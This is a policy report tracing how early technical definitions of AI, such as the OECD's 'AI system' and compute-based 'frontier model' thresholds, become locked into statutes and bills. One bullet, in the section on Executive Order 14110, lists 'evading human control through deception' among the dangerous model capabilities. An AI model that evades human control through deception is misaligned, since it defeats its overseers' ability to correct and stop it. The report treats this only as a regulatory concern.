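# How early technical definitions of AI become fixed in law

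## How a technical definition becomes law

Lawmakers seldom coin the terms they use in laws on artificial intelligence (AI). They took "AI system", "frontier model" and "red-teaming" from research papers, standards committees, international organisations and government testing bodies, along with numbers such as 10^26, a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators often use this wording for a purpose its authors did not have in mind. The authors can revise their text at any time, but a statute usually keeps the old words until a legislature amends it, and by then other laws may depend on them too. Definitional lock-in occurs when later laws keep using a definition because it is difficult to change, even though its authors have revised it or the evidence or technology has changed.

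### What a legal definition does

The definition in a statute determines who has duties under it. One provision sets the scope ("this regulation applies to AI systems") and another defines the term, so a company whose product falls outside the definition can ignore the rest of the law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts definitions of general-purpose AI by what brings a system into scope: a written description that the system matches, a numerical threshold such as training compute, the context of use, formal designation by a public authority, or the kind of content the system produces. Some laws combine several of these.

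A legal definition of AI has to meet requirements that a researcher's definition does not. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) draws six of them from European and American law and from good drafting practice. The definition should cover all cases that need regulation and exclude those that do not. It should be precise and understandable to non-experts. Applying it should take little effort and require only information that people typically have. It should also remain usable as the technology advances.

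Schuett then compared existing definitions of AI from computer scientists, philosophers, legal scholars and governments with the list, and most did badly. A definition based on the ability to achieve goals covers a program that plays board games, which nobody needs to regulate. It leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails at its goal. The existing definitions did well only on flexibility, since some have lasted for decades. Schuett concedes that the grading is subjective, but it points to a real trade-off. A vague definition goes out of date slowly because it commits the law to little, while one that relies on a number is easy to apply but can be outdated within a few years.

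Congress wrote the first American statutory definition of AI in 2018 for the Department of Defense, in section 238(g) of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act. It offers five alternative descriptions, ranging from systems that learn from experience to techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook edited by Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), Mark Dalton argues that this breadth suited the department because one senior official could oversee every AI project and a wide range of programmes could ask for AI money. The same breadth is a fault in a regulation, because the phrase about cognitive tasks arguably covers basic statistical models and rule-based software. Courts have hardly interpreted the definition, so the case against reusing it rests more on its wording than on recorded harm.

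The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote its definition of an AI system for international coordination, and states that the definition deliberately leaves liability aside. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act nonetheless uses terms derived from the OECD's to divide obligations between companies that supply models and those that supply systems.

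Some laws could avoid the term "AI". Schuett recommends that lawmakers name the technical approaches, applications and capabilities that cause a particular risk. Nicholas Garcia, in the closing essay of the web edition of Aspen Digital's handbook, recommends considering laws that regulate conduct or harm and never mention AI. Such laws can still contain technical assumptions. Garcia gives the example of early internet copyright law, whose notice-and-takedown duties were based on the assumption that a central intermediary could respond to complaints, and so favoured large platforms over peer-to-peer networks.

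### Who writes the definitions

Six bodies recur in the history of AI definitions:

- The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, works through expert groups in which officials sit with specialists from companies, universities, trade unions and civil society.
- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of the two main international standards organisations, and national standards bodies fill it with experts from industry, universities and government.
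- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the European committee for AI standards, where delegations from national standards bodies sit, many of their experts employed by companies.
- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) consists of government scientists and engineers, as does its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former US AI Safety Institute.
- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science and technology ministry, employs researchers, many of whom came from AI companies and universities.
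- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and its members are AI developers.

None of the six makes law. Their texts acquire legal force only when a legislature or a regulator takes them up.

### The routes into law

The simplest way to put a technical definition into law is to copy it. *AI Watermarking* (2026) found a common phrase, "generated in whole or in part with the use of artificial intelligence", in American bills on labelling AI-generated content, from states as far apart as Mississippi and New York. A copied definition has no legal tie to its source, so it stays the same when the source changes, and later readers can't tell from the text where the words came from.

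Copying also occurs in documents below the level of statute. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counted identical runs of five, eight and ten words in the guidance that American states give their schools. In one example, the guidance from West Virginia and Utah shares wording with a template from TeachAI, an outside education initiative. The counts measure overlap and do not show who copied whom.

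A law can also borrow a definition from an older statute. Several executive orders from both the Biden and Trump administrations give "artificial intelligence" the meaning it has in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which Congress enacted in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. This saves drafting and keeps the wording uniform, but later amendments to the definition may not carry over. American courts have traditionally read a statute's reference to a specific section as adopting that section's text as it stood when the referring statute was enacted, unless that statute indicates otherwise.

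Incorporation by reference works the same way with texts from outside the legislature. A static reference fixes one edition. The federal accessibility rules for government technology, known as Section 508, require version 2.0 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which an industry consortium published in 2008. The consortium issued new versions in 2018 and 2023, but the rules still require 2.0. A dynamic reference follows the outside text as it changes. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, refers companies to the "latest version" of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This keeps the reference current, but it also lets NIST change what the statute refers to without a vote in Colorado. American state courts have sometimes rejected dynamic references as an unlawful delegation of legislative power.

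In the European Union, the European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, their committees write it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the law. Toy makers have long relied on the EN 71 series for this presumption, and the AI Act extends the method to high-risk AI systems. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that departs from it has to prove compliance another way.

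Agency guidance explains the statutory words without changing them. In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on what counts as an AI system under the AI Act. Agencies can issue and revise guidance quickly. It does not bind the courts, but companies tend to follow it until a court disagrees.

### Four families of definitions

The fullest account of how American drafters choose among these routes is a handbook published in March 2026 by Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. Cavello and colleagues commissioned experts to analyse influential definitions, comparing each with its predecessor and explaining why its drafters wrote it, what it covers and how others received it. They also interviewed legislative staff and policy drafters. They conclude that almost every AI definition in existing or proposed law belongs to one of four lineages, each descended from its own source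 text.

| Lineage | Founding text | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | McCain National Defense Authorization Act, 2018 | Five broad descriptions of systems and techniques |
| AI system | OECD Recommendation, 2019 | What a machine-based system produces, and its autonomy |
| Automated decision system | Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill of 2019 | The effect on decisions, whatever the technology |
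| General-purpose AI | EU AI Act, 2024 | The breadth of tasks a model can serve |

Drafters often take phrases from more than one family of definitions. The defence definition is the one other laws most often adopt unchanged, by reference. The third family comes from a bill that Congress never passed, but California's privacy regulator used its approach in draft rules.

The editors report from interviews and background conversations that drafters often reused definitions wholesale, even for laws with very different goals, or lightly modified or combined them. The assumptions behind the original definition were hard to see afterwards. Drafters also sometimes left out companion terms that had narrowed its scope, such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision". The editors chose influential definitions rather than cataloguing them all, so the handbook is good evidence that drafters reuse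 definitions and of how they do it, but weaker evidence of how often this goes wrong.

### When reuse becomes lock-in

The idea that an early choice can outlive its reasons comes from economic history. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why keyboards still have the QWERTY layout. Christopher Sholes developed a similar layout by trial and error around 1870 to keep the typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. By the 1890s engineers knew how to build typewriters without that problem, yet the industry settled on QWERTY at that time.

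David gave three reasons. The first was that a keyboard was useful only with a typist who knew its layout, which he called technical interrelatedness. The second was economies of scale. As offices bought more QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, and as more typists learned it, offices had more reason to buy the machines. The third was that the investment in training was nearly irreversible, because retraining a typist cost more than refitting a machine and manufacturers therefore adapted to the typists.

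An urn of coloured balls is a simple mathematical model of lock-in. Each time someone draws a ball at random, they return it with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one black ball, the chance of drawing red is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 after one red draw and 3/4 after two. Over time the proportions settle at a level that the early draws largely determine. In a generalised version with unbounded increasing returns, the share of one colour approaches 100 per cent with probability one, but nobody can tell in advance which colour it will be. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In Arthur's model, chance events could commit an economy to a path that was not necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies could not easily change.

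In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) extended the argument to institutions, comparing organisations' communication codes to long-lived capital equipment. The comparison also suits a statutory definition, because contracts, compliance manuals, reporting forms and court rulings come to depend on it, and each would need revision if the wording changed.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute how much of this amounts to a failure. They separate three situations that the literature tends to conflate. In "first-degree" path dependence, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the "second-degree" form, the choice turns out to be inferior, which is regrettable but not a mistake, because nobody could have known it at the time. Only the "third-degree" form involves an avoidable error, in which people passed up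 a feasible better option even though they knew, or could have known, that its benefits exceeded its costs. People who lose from a bad standard have a reason to organise a switch, and Liebowitz and Margolis find third-degree cases hard to establish in theory or in fact. They also consider the QWERTY story highly problematic.

That reply is strongest for markets, because an inventor can profit from selling a better keyboard, but nobody can profit from selling a better statutory definition. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their negative finding to private markets and add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Their distinction still matters for law, because being outdated does not by itself make a definition harmful. The burden of amending it may exceed the benefit.

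Shared wording also has value of its own. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who has worked on AI bills with colleagues in other states, told a conference that aligned definitions should make compliance easier, as IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* reports. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, convened a working group of more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states, though it stopped coordinating the group by February 2025. On state privacy laws, the forum's Keir Lamont told Axios (2024), in *Notes from inside the policy patchwork*, that most companies can build one compliance operation to cover the variations. Sun and colleagues see both effects in the OECD's influence: convergence on its terms helped international harmonisation and spread their ambiguities at the same time. Reuse alone therefore proves nothing. A definition is locked in when three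 conditions hold together:

1. Later legal texts reuse the wording, by copying it or by referring to it.
2. Its basis has moved on, because the authors have revised it, the evidence has changed or the technology has.
3. Change is costly, whether in legislative effort, in lost alignment with other laws or in compliance work that companies would have to redo.

The Section 508 rule clearly meets the first two conditions. It meets the third only to a degree, because a federal agency can update the rule without Congress. In 2024 the Justice Department chose version 2.1 of the same guidelines for state and local government websites, so the two federal rules now require different versions.

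### Statute or regulation

How hard a definition is to change depends heavily on whether it is in a statute or a regulation. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, compares statutory definitions, which a legislature enacts, with regulatory definitions, which an agency issues under powers granted by the legislature. Passing a statute takes more political effort and can be vetoed at more points, but statutes have more democratic legitimacy and are not open to several legal challenges that can defeat a regulation. Agencies can write more detailed definitions, draw on specialists and revise more often.

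Agency rules can also be slow to change. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed change, take public comments and respond to them, which takes from several months to several years. It then normally has to wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

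Many laws pair a broad definition in the statute with a detailed one in the regulation. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, had the same structure. It described the most capable AI models in general terms and required the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which illustrates the weakness of definitions that rest on executive action alone. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission adjust the Act's compute threshold by delegated act, a measure that changes specified parts of a law without a new legislative procedure.

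### What *Loper Bright* changed

In June 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* changed the balance between the two levels. Since *Chevron* (1984), federal courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have chosen another. The Supreme Court ended that practice, so judges must now find the best reading themselves and may treat the agency's view only as informed advice.

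A federal energy law covers "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were too powerful to count as small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. The Institute for Law and AI's paper suggests that the department would probably find it harder to win today. Unless the court found that Congress had implicitly left the matter to the department, it would compare the two readings and choose the one more faithful to the statute. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, made this kind of judgment itself in January 2025, when it decided which statutory category broadband belongs to.

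Another part of the reasoning may matter more for definitions that need to keep pace with a technology. The Supreme Court repeats an earlier statement that "every statute's meaning is fixed at the time of enactment", and it gives particular weight to agency readings that date from the statute's passage and have stayed consistent since. Under *Chevron*, an agency could change its reading and still receive deference. Now a revised reading carries less weight in court than an old one, so agencies have a reason to leave an ageing interpretation alone.

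The introduction to the Aspen handbook goes further and tells policymakers that "they can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies". That is wrong. Congress can no longer delegate by leaving a term vague, but the *Loper Bright* judgment says that it may give an agency discretion and often has. The judgment's examples include statutes that expressly delegate the power to give meaning to a particular term, such as a labour law that exempts workers who provide "companionship services", as the Secretary of Labor's regulations define and delimit that phrase. The Sixth Circuit has since read that provision as an express delegation, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Express Delegation After Loper Bright*. *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (Hickman and Wildermuth, 2025) stresses that courts should review such delegated choices with more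 restraint.

Express delegation has limits too. Congress has to foresee which term will need updating, and an agency with power to raise a compute threshold might have no power to replace compute with another measure. A very broad grant invites a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation for decisions of major economic and political significance. In practice, the shift after *Loper Bright* may be smaller than either side expected. A Justice Department attorney said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings since the ruling (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*), though the department defends those agencies in court. *Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute on federal agencies, so it does not govern how state courts treat a state regulator's reading of a state AI law, and states have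 enacted much of the American legislation that defines AI.

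## "AI system": the OECD definition and its copies

In May 2019 the OECD's member countries adopted a definition of "AI system", and Congress put most of its wording into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The OECD replaced the definition in November 2023. The European Union, the Council of Europe and Colorado used the new wording in 2024, but the American statute still has the old one.

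### From section 238(g) to the OECD text

Section 238(g), the American defence definition of August 2018, came first. A technology has to match only one of the five descriptions that Cavello and colleagues reprint from it:

1. a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learns from experience and improves with data
2. a system that handles tasks calling for human-like perception, cognition, planning or physical action, among other abilities
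3. a system "designed to think or act like a human", including neural networks
4. a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task
5. a system "designed to act rationally", such as a software agent or a robot that pursues goals by perceiving, planning and acting

Much of this depends on a comparison with people, so a court would first have to decide what human-like perception or thinking involves. The OECD avoided that problem by focusing on what a system produces. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that the organisation also defined "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is "more tangible and actionable" for policymakers.

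An expert group did the preparatory work for the OECD text. According to an OECD background note (2024), the group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, chaired by Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister. National delegations and the European Commission supplied 33 of the 55 members on the OECD's list. The others came from companies (including IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI), trade unions, universities and civil society groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher from Slovenia, and Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecommunications regulator, moderated the "What is AI" subgroup. Wael Diab, who chaired the international standards subcommittee SC 42, also contributed.

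The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives" and so influences "real or virtual environments". It adds that AI systems operate with "varying levels of autonomy". In *OECD Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the Aspen handbook's entry on this text, Custis welcomes the absence of words such as "model" and "algorithm", because a definition without them can cover technology that specialists might not consider AI.

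### The 2019 wording in American law

The Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, uses the OECD's wording to define "artificial intelligence". The definition, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), leaves out the sentence on autonomy and adds three steps: AI systems perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to formulate options for information or action. These steps resemble a 2018 description by the OECD's experts, in which sensors collect data, "operational logic" interprets it and actuators act on the result.

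Nathan Walker writes in his handbook entry on the 2020 act that it was meant to give federal agencies a single definition. The 2020 definition did not replace the one in section 238(g), which the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and a 2025 White House budget office memorandum still use. Six executive orders use the 2020 definition. One of them, Executive Order 14110, was issued on 30 October 2023, nine days before the OECD changed its own definition.

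NIST followed the OECD's original wording less closely. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 describes an AI system as "engineered or machine-based", with "engineered" taken from an international standard. It also refers to "a given set of objectives", omitting "human-defined", and to systems that "generate outputs". The OECD made similar changes ten months later.

### What the OECD changed in 2023

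The OECD had until 2024 to review the whole Recommendation, but it revised the definition first, on 8 November 2023. It revised the rest in May 2024, so some writers call the new wording the 2024 definition. The OECD attributed the change to the arrival of generative AI and a wish to align with rules being negotiated in the European Union and Japan, which would in turn copy its definition.

The phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" replaced "human-defined objectives". An objective is explicit when a developer programs it directly, for example as an error for the system to minimise. The OECD's example of implicit objectives is ChatGPT, which acquired them partly by imitating human writing and partly from human feedback. A self-driving system that follows traffic rules also has the implicit objective of protecting lives, because the rules serve that purpose even though the program contains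 no such goal.

The new text also changed the verb, from a system that can "make" predictions in 2019 to one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Engineers normally use "inference" for the step when a finished model turns an input into an output, such as when an image classifier takes in pixels and returns a label. The OECD's explanatory memorandum of 2024 also applies the phrase to the earlier stage, when developers derive the model from data.

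The OECD added "content" to predictions, recommendations and decisions in the list of outputs, to make clear that the definition covers systems that produce text, images or video. It presented the addition as a clarification because it regards content as technically a subset of the other three. The new text also puts "such as" before the list, so the list is no longer exhaustive. The OECD also replaced "real" with "physical" as the opposite of "virtual", since virtual environments are real too.

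The definition's last sentence now covers adaptiveness, meaning that some systems keep changing in use, as voice recognition does when it adjusts to its user. It also makes clear that autonomy and adaptiveness vary between systems. Readers could take the 2019 wording to mean that a single system's autonomy varied over time.

### Which version the later laws follow

| Text | Objectives | What the system does | Outputs | Autonomy and adaptiveness |
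|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "human-defined" | makes outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), January 2021 | "human-defined" | makes outputs, in three steps | the same three | neither |
| NIST framework, January 2023 | "a given set of objectives" | generates outputs | the same three, as examples | "varying levels of autonomy" |
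| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate outputs | content added, as examples | systems "vary" in both |
| Colorado AI Act, May 2024 | "any explicit or implicit objective" | "infers" how to generate outputs | content included, as examples | neither |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate outputs | content included, as examples | "varying levels of autonomy"; "may exhibit adaptiveness" |
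| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate outputs | content included, as examples | systems "vary" in both |

Custis lists Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act among the uses of the 2019 definition, but the Act follows the 2023 version. The second half of Article 3(1) repeats 30 consecutive words of the 2023 text, including "implicit", "infers" and "content". Only the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" comes from the 2019 version. The error may come from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which did refer to human-defined objectives and included an annex of programming techniques.

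The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, copied the new text most closely. The main change in Article 2 of its Framework Convention on AI is that outputs "may" influence an environment, rather than "can" as in the OECD text.

### A chatbot and a regression

Two simple cases show how much turns on the changed words. Suppose that an estate agent's program estimates the price of a flat from its floor area:

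price = a + b × area

The program uses least squares to choose the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared differences between its estimates and the prices of past sales. If a = 40,000 and b = 3,000, it values a flat of 70 square metres at 250,000.

The 2019 text covers this program because a person chose its objective and its predictions influence asking prices. The program doesn't act independently, but "varying levels of autonomy" sets no minimum. The 2023 text also covers it if "infers" includes working out a and b from data, as the OECD's memorandum indicates. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* lists linear and logistic regression among machine-learning techniques. (Logistic regression estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a borrower's default.) *A.I. go by many names* (2024) points out that regression programs also technically meet a standard textbook definition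 of AI as agents that perceive an environment and maximise a goal.

If the estate agent types in a and b from experience, whether the program counts as an AI system depends on the word "infers". The formula still makes a prediction for a human-defined objective, so the 2019 text arguably still covers it. Under the 2023 text, the agent's lawyer could argue that the program doesn't infer how to generate its output, because a person specified how. The lawyer would have a better argument under the American statute, which describes AI systems as forming their models by automated analysis.

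A chatbot that writes a poem presents the opposite difficulty, because the 2019 text does not clearly cover it. In ordinary language a poem is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, although a specialist would say that the model predicts the text piece by piece. The chatbot's developers chose how to train it, but they did not define every objective it acquired in training. The 2023 text settles both points by listing "content" among the outputs and allowing objectives to be "implicit". It also mentions "adaptiveness", but a chatbot that stays fixed after release still qualifies.

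The gap has mattered little in American practice so far. Executive Order 14110 used the old definition of AI but still treated generative AI as a class of AI models. Walker thinks the 2020 wording can cover generative systems, but recommends that Congress add them explicitly to prevent a narrower reading.

### The Commission's guidelines

The European definition began to apply on 2 February 2025. The European Commission published draft guidelines that month and the final text in July. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break Article 3(1) into seven elements and treat the ability to infer as indispensable. The autonomy element excludes very little, because a system meets it by producing an output that a person has not exactly specified, even if someone has to enter every input by hand. Adaptiveness is optional because of the word "may"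 in the definition.

The harder part is the list of exclusions, which rests largely on recital 12, an explanatory passage of the Act that excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Commission excludes spreadsheets without AI functions, sales dashboards, and programs that forecast tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. It also excludes systems for improving mathematical optimisation, in a passage that mentions linear and logistic regression, because it says these systems can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". It suggests that many years of established use may be a sign of this.

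*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wrote in response to the draft, rejects this reasoning. ICCL argues that under Recital 12 the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing, and that a technique's age has no bearing on what it does. It also argues that the passage excludes regression only when it serves to speed up optimisation, so a logistic regression that assesses eligibility for public benefits would remain an AI system. This reading is more convincing, because the Commission distinguishes between improving a system's computational performance and adjusting its decision-making model. The final guidelines nevertheless kept the disputed wording. The status of the estate agent's regression remains uncertain, since the Commission also excludes any system whose performance "a basic statistical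 learning rule" could achieve.

The guidelines are also inconsistent about chess. They exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules, yet they include "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. The OECD, whose definition the Act copied, uses IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an example of an AI system that reasons without learning from data. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an article by lawyers in Data Protection Report, finds no obvious logic behind the draft's examples.

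Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning. In Conventus Law's *EU*, lawyers at Linklaters suggest that the uncertainty may matter little, because the Act places its main duties on narrow categories of use that usually need sophisticated technology. That is probably true of most products. Credit scoring is an exception. The Act generally classes it as high-risk, but lenders have long done it with logistic regression, so whether the Act's duties apply depends on the definition.

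### Breadth and the case for a shared text

The Aspen handbook's most detailed criticism of the 2023 wording comes from Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. She considers "implicit objectives" unclear and objects that the revision removed the human developer from the definition. "Infers" suggests thought to most readers and does not fit rule-based programs such as ELIZA, an early chatbot. The definition also covers conventional weather forecasting, which applies physics equations to sensor readings and which few people would call AI.

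The weather example is strong because almost any software that forecasts something fits the definition. The complaint about developers is legally weaker because the definition does not determine who is liable. The OECD also says that an AI system's objectives always trace back to a human, even when they are implicit.

Another common complaint is that the definition is vague about autonomy. Custis attributes this complaint to the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, citing her 2022 *Wired* essay. But according to the Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, the essay mainly opposed a proposal to restrict the EU definition to "complex" machine learning. Bryson feared that a narrower definition would leave important systems without oversight.

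A broad definition does less harm if the rest of the law narrows its effect. In *Defining "AI"*, a presentation on the Colorado legislature's website, the law professor Margot Kaminski notes that legal definitions of AI are often broad and that other provisions do the "gatekeeping", for instance by limiting duties to systems with significant effects on people. The OECD likewise expects lawmakers to add criteria for particular uses.

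The main argument for keeping a common definition is still that it makes compliance easier across jurisdictions. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, recommends the OECD's definition to legislators. Mitchell knows of no practitioners in industry who use it. A company can support the definition even if its engineers don't need it to build products, because its lawyers need to predict which products the law covers.

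### The old wording in a new bill

A shared text loses some of that value when its copies follow different editions. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill on federal oversight of the most capable AI models. Section 2(3) defines AI by reference to 15 U.S.C. 9401, so the bill relies on "human-defined objectives" and a list of outputs that omits "content". The OECD had replaced both more than two and a half years earlier.

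The same clause gives "artificial intelligence model" its meaning in section 9401, but that section does not define the term. It defines eleven terms, including "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and uses the word "models" only to describe how AI systems work. The bill defines a "foundation model" as a kind of artificial intelligence model and a "frontier model" as a kind of foundation model, so its central category depends on a term with no statutory meaning. A court could use the term's ordinary meaning, and Congress could correct the bill before passing it. Executive Order 14110 had avoided this problem because it used the statutory definition of AI but included a separate definition of "AI model".

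This is lock-in, though so far it is mild. New texts still use the 2020 definition even though its source has changed, but there is little sign that any important system has escaped regulation because of the old wording. Congress could update section 9401(3) with a short amendment, but laws that already refer to the section might keep the earlier meaning, so a thorough revision would have to deal with them too.

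Colorado changed course more easily, repealing its 2024 act in May 2026 before it had taken effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government about the act's demands, so the OECD wording disappeared along with the duties that critics disliked. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), regulates "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and uses computation to produce information for decisions about individuals. It excludes tools such as calculators, databases and spam filters. The new definition covers a lender's logistic regression whether or not the model "infers" anything.

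## "Frontier model" in American statutes and bills

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for companies that train a "frontier model". A bill in Congress would add a federal version. The laws and the bill all define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The researchers who brought the phrase into policy debates in July 2023 had defined it by the risk a model might pose to public safety, but California enacted its computation threshold 26 months later.

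### "Foundation model" and "frontier AI"

The American definitions start from an older term, "foundation model". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a paper by more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford University, introduced the term in August 2021. Its first author was Rishi Bommasani. The paper defined a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The researchers chose "foundation" because many applications are built on the same unfinished model, so a flaw in that model can spread to all of them. The definition set no minimum size and did not require a model to be dangerous.

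*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, added danger to the definition. It defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Several co-authors worked for companies that such a definition would cover: Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage at OpenAI, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho at Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. Others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Jonas Schuett, who in 2019 had published the six requirements for a legal definition of AI, was also a co-author.

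The paper's definition was not ready for use in a statute. The paper explained that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and may go unnoticed until after release, so a company could not always know whether it had a frontier model. An appendix discussed measurable substitutes, including training compute.

The Frontier Model Forum published its own definition when four AI companies founded it later that month. It defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this covers only models more capable than any that exist, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. Anderljung and colleagues had based their definition on a level of danger, regardless of what other models could do.

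A numerical threshold meant to cover the most capable models of the day has to rise as developers use more computation. One meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger may have to fall, because developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation. American legislators adopted the word "frontier" without deciding between these two aims.

### Executive Order 14110's description and its number

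President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation model". Such a model was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data), and was applicable across a wide range of contexts. It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

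- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- evading human control through deception

A model met the description even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

The duty to report to the government had a separate trigger. Until the Commerce Department set the technical conditions for reporting, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats the description and the trigger as complementary definitions of one term, but a model could meet one without meeting the other. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations might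 be useless to a weapon-maker, while one trained with fewer might be dangerous. A company could also calculate the number of operations before training began, whereas it had to build and test the model to apply the description.

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the stopgap was the only reporting threshold the order had. By then, a state legislature had already considered using that threshold.

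### SB 1047 and the veto

California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, used the order's reporting threshold to define a "covered model". The first version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This benchmark test accounted for future efficiency gains, so the law would still have applied to developers who later matched a 2024 model with a tenth of the computation. The test was hard to use, however, because a developer would have had to compare an unfinished model with a hypothetical one. The legislature removed it that summer.

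The amended bill instead required that training cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model that someone else fine-tuned from a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could raise or lower the threshold of 10^26 operations.

SB 1047 moved the dangers listed in the executive order into a separate definition of the "critical harm" that developers had to guard against, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The later texts also use the amount of compute to determine which companies have duties, and a list of dangers to determine what those companies must look for.

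Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also wrote that adaptability was critical when regulating a young technology. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which sets the same threshold and gives no agency the power to change it, so the threshold was probably not the main obstacle. SB 1047 would have required safeguards before training, including the ability to shut a model down, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their safety practices and report incidents.

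### The expert report and SB 53

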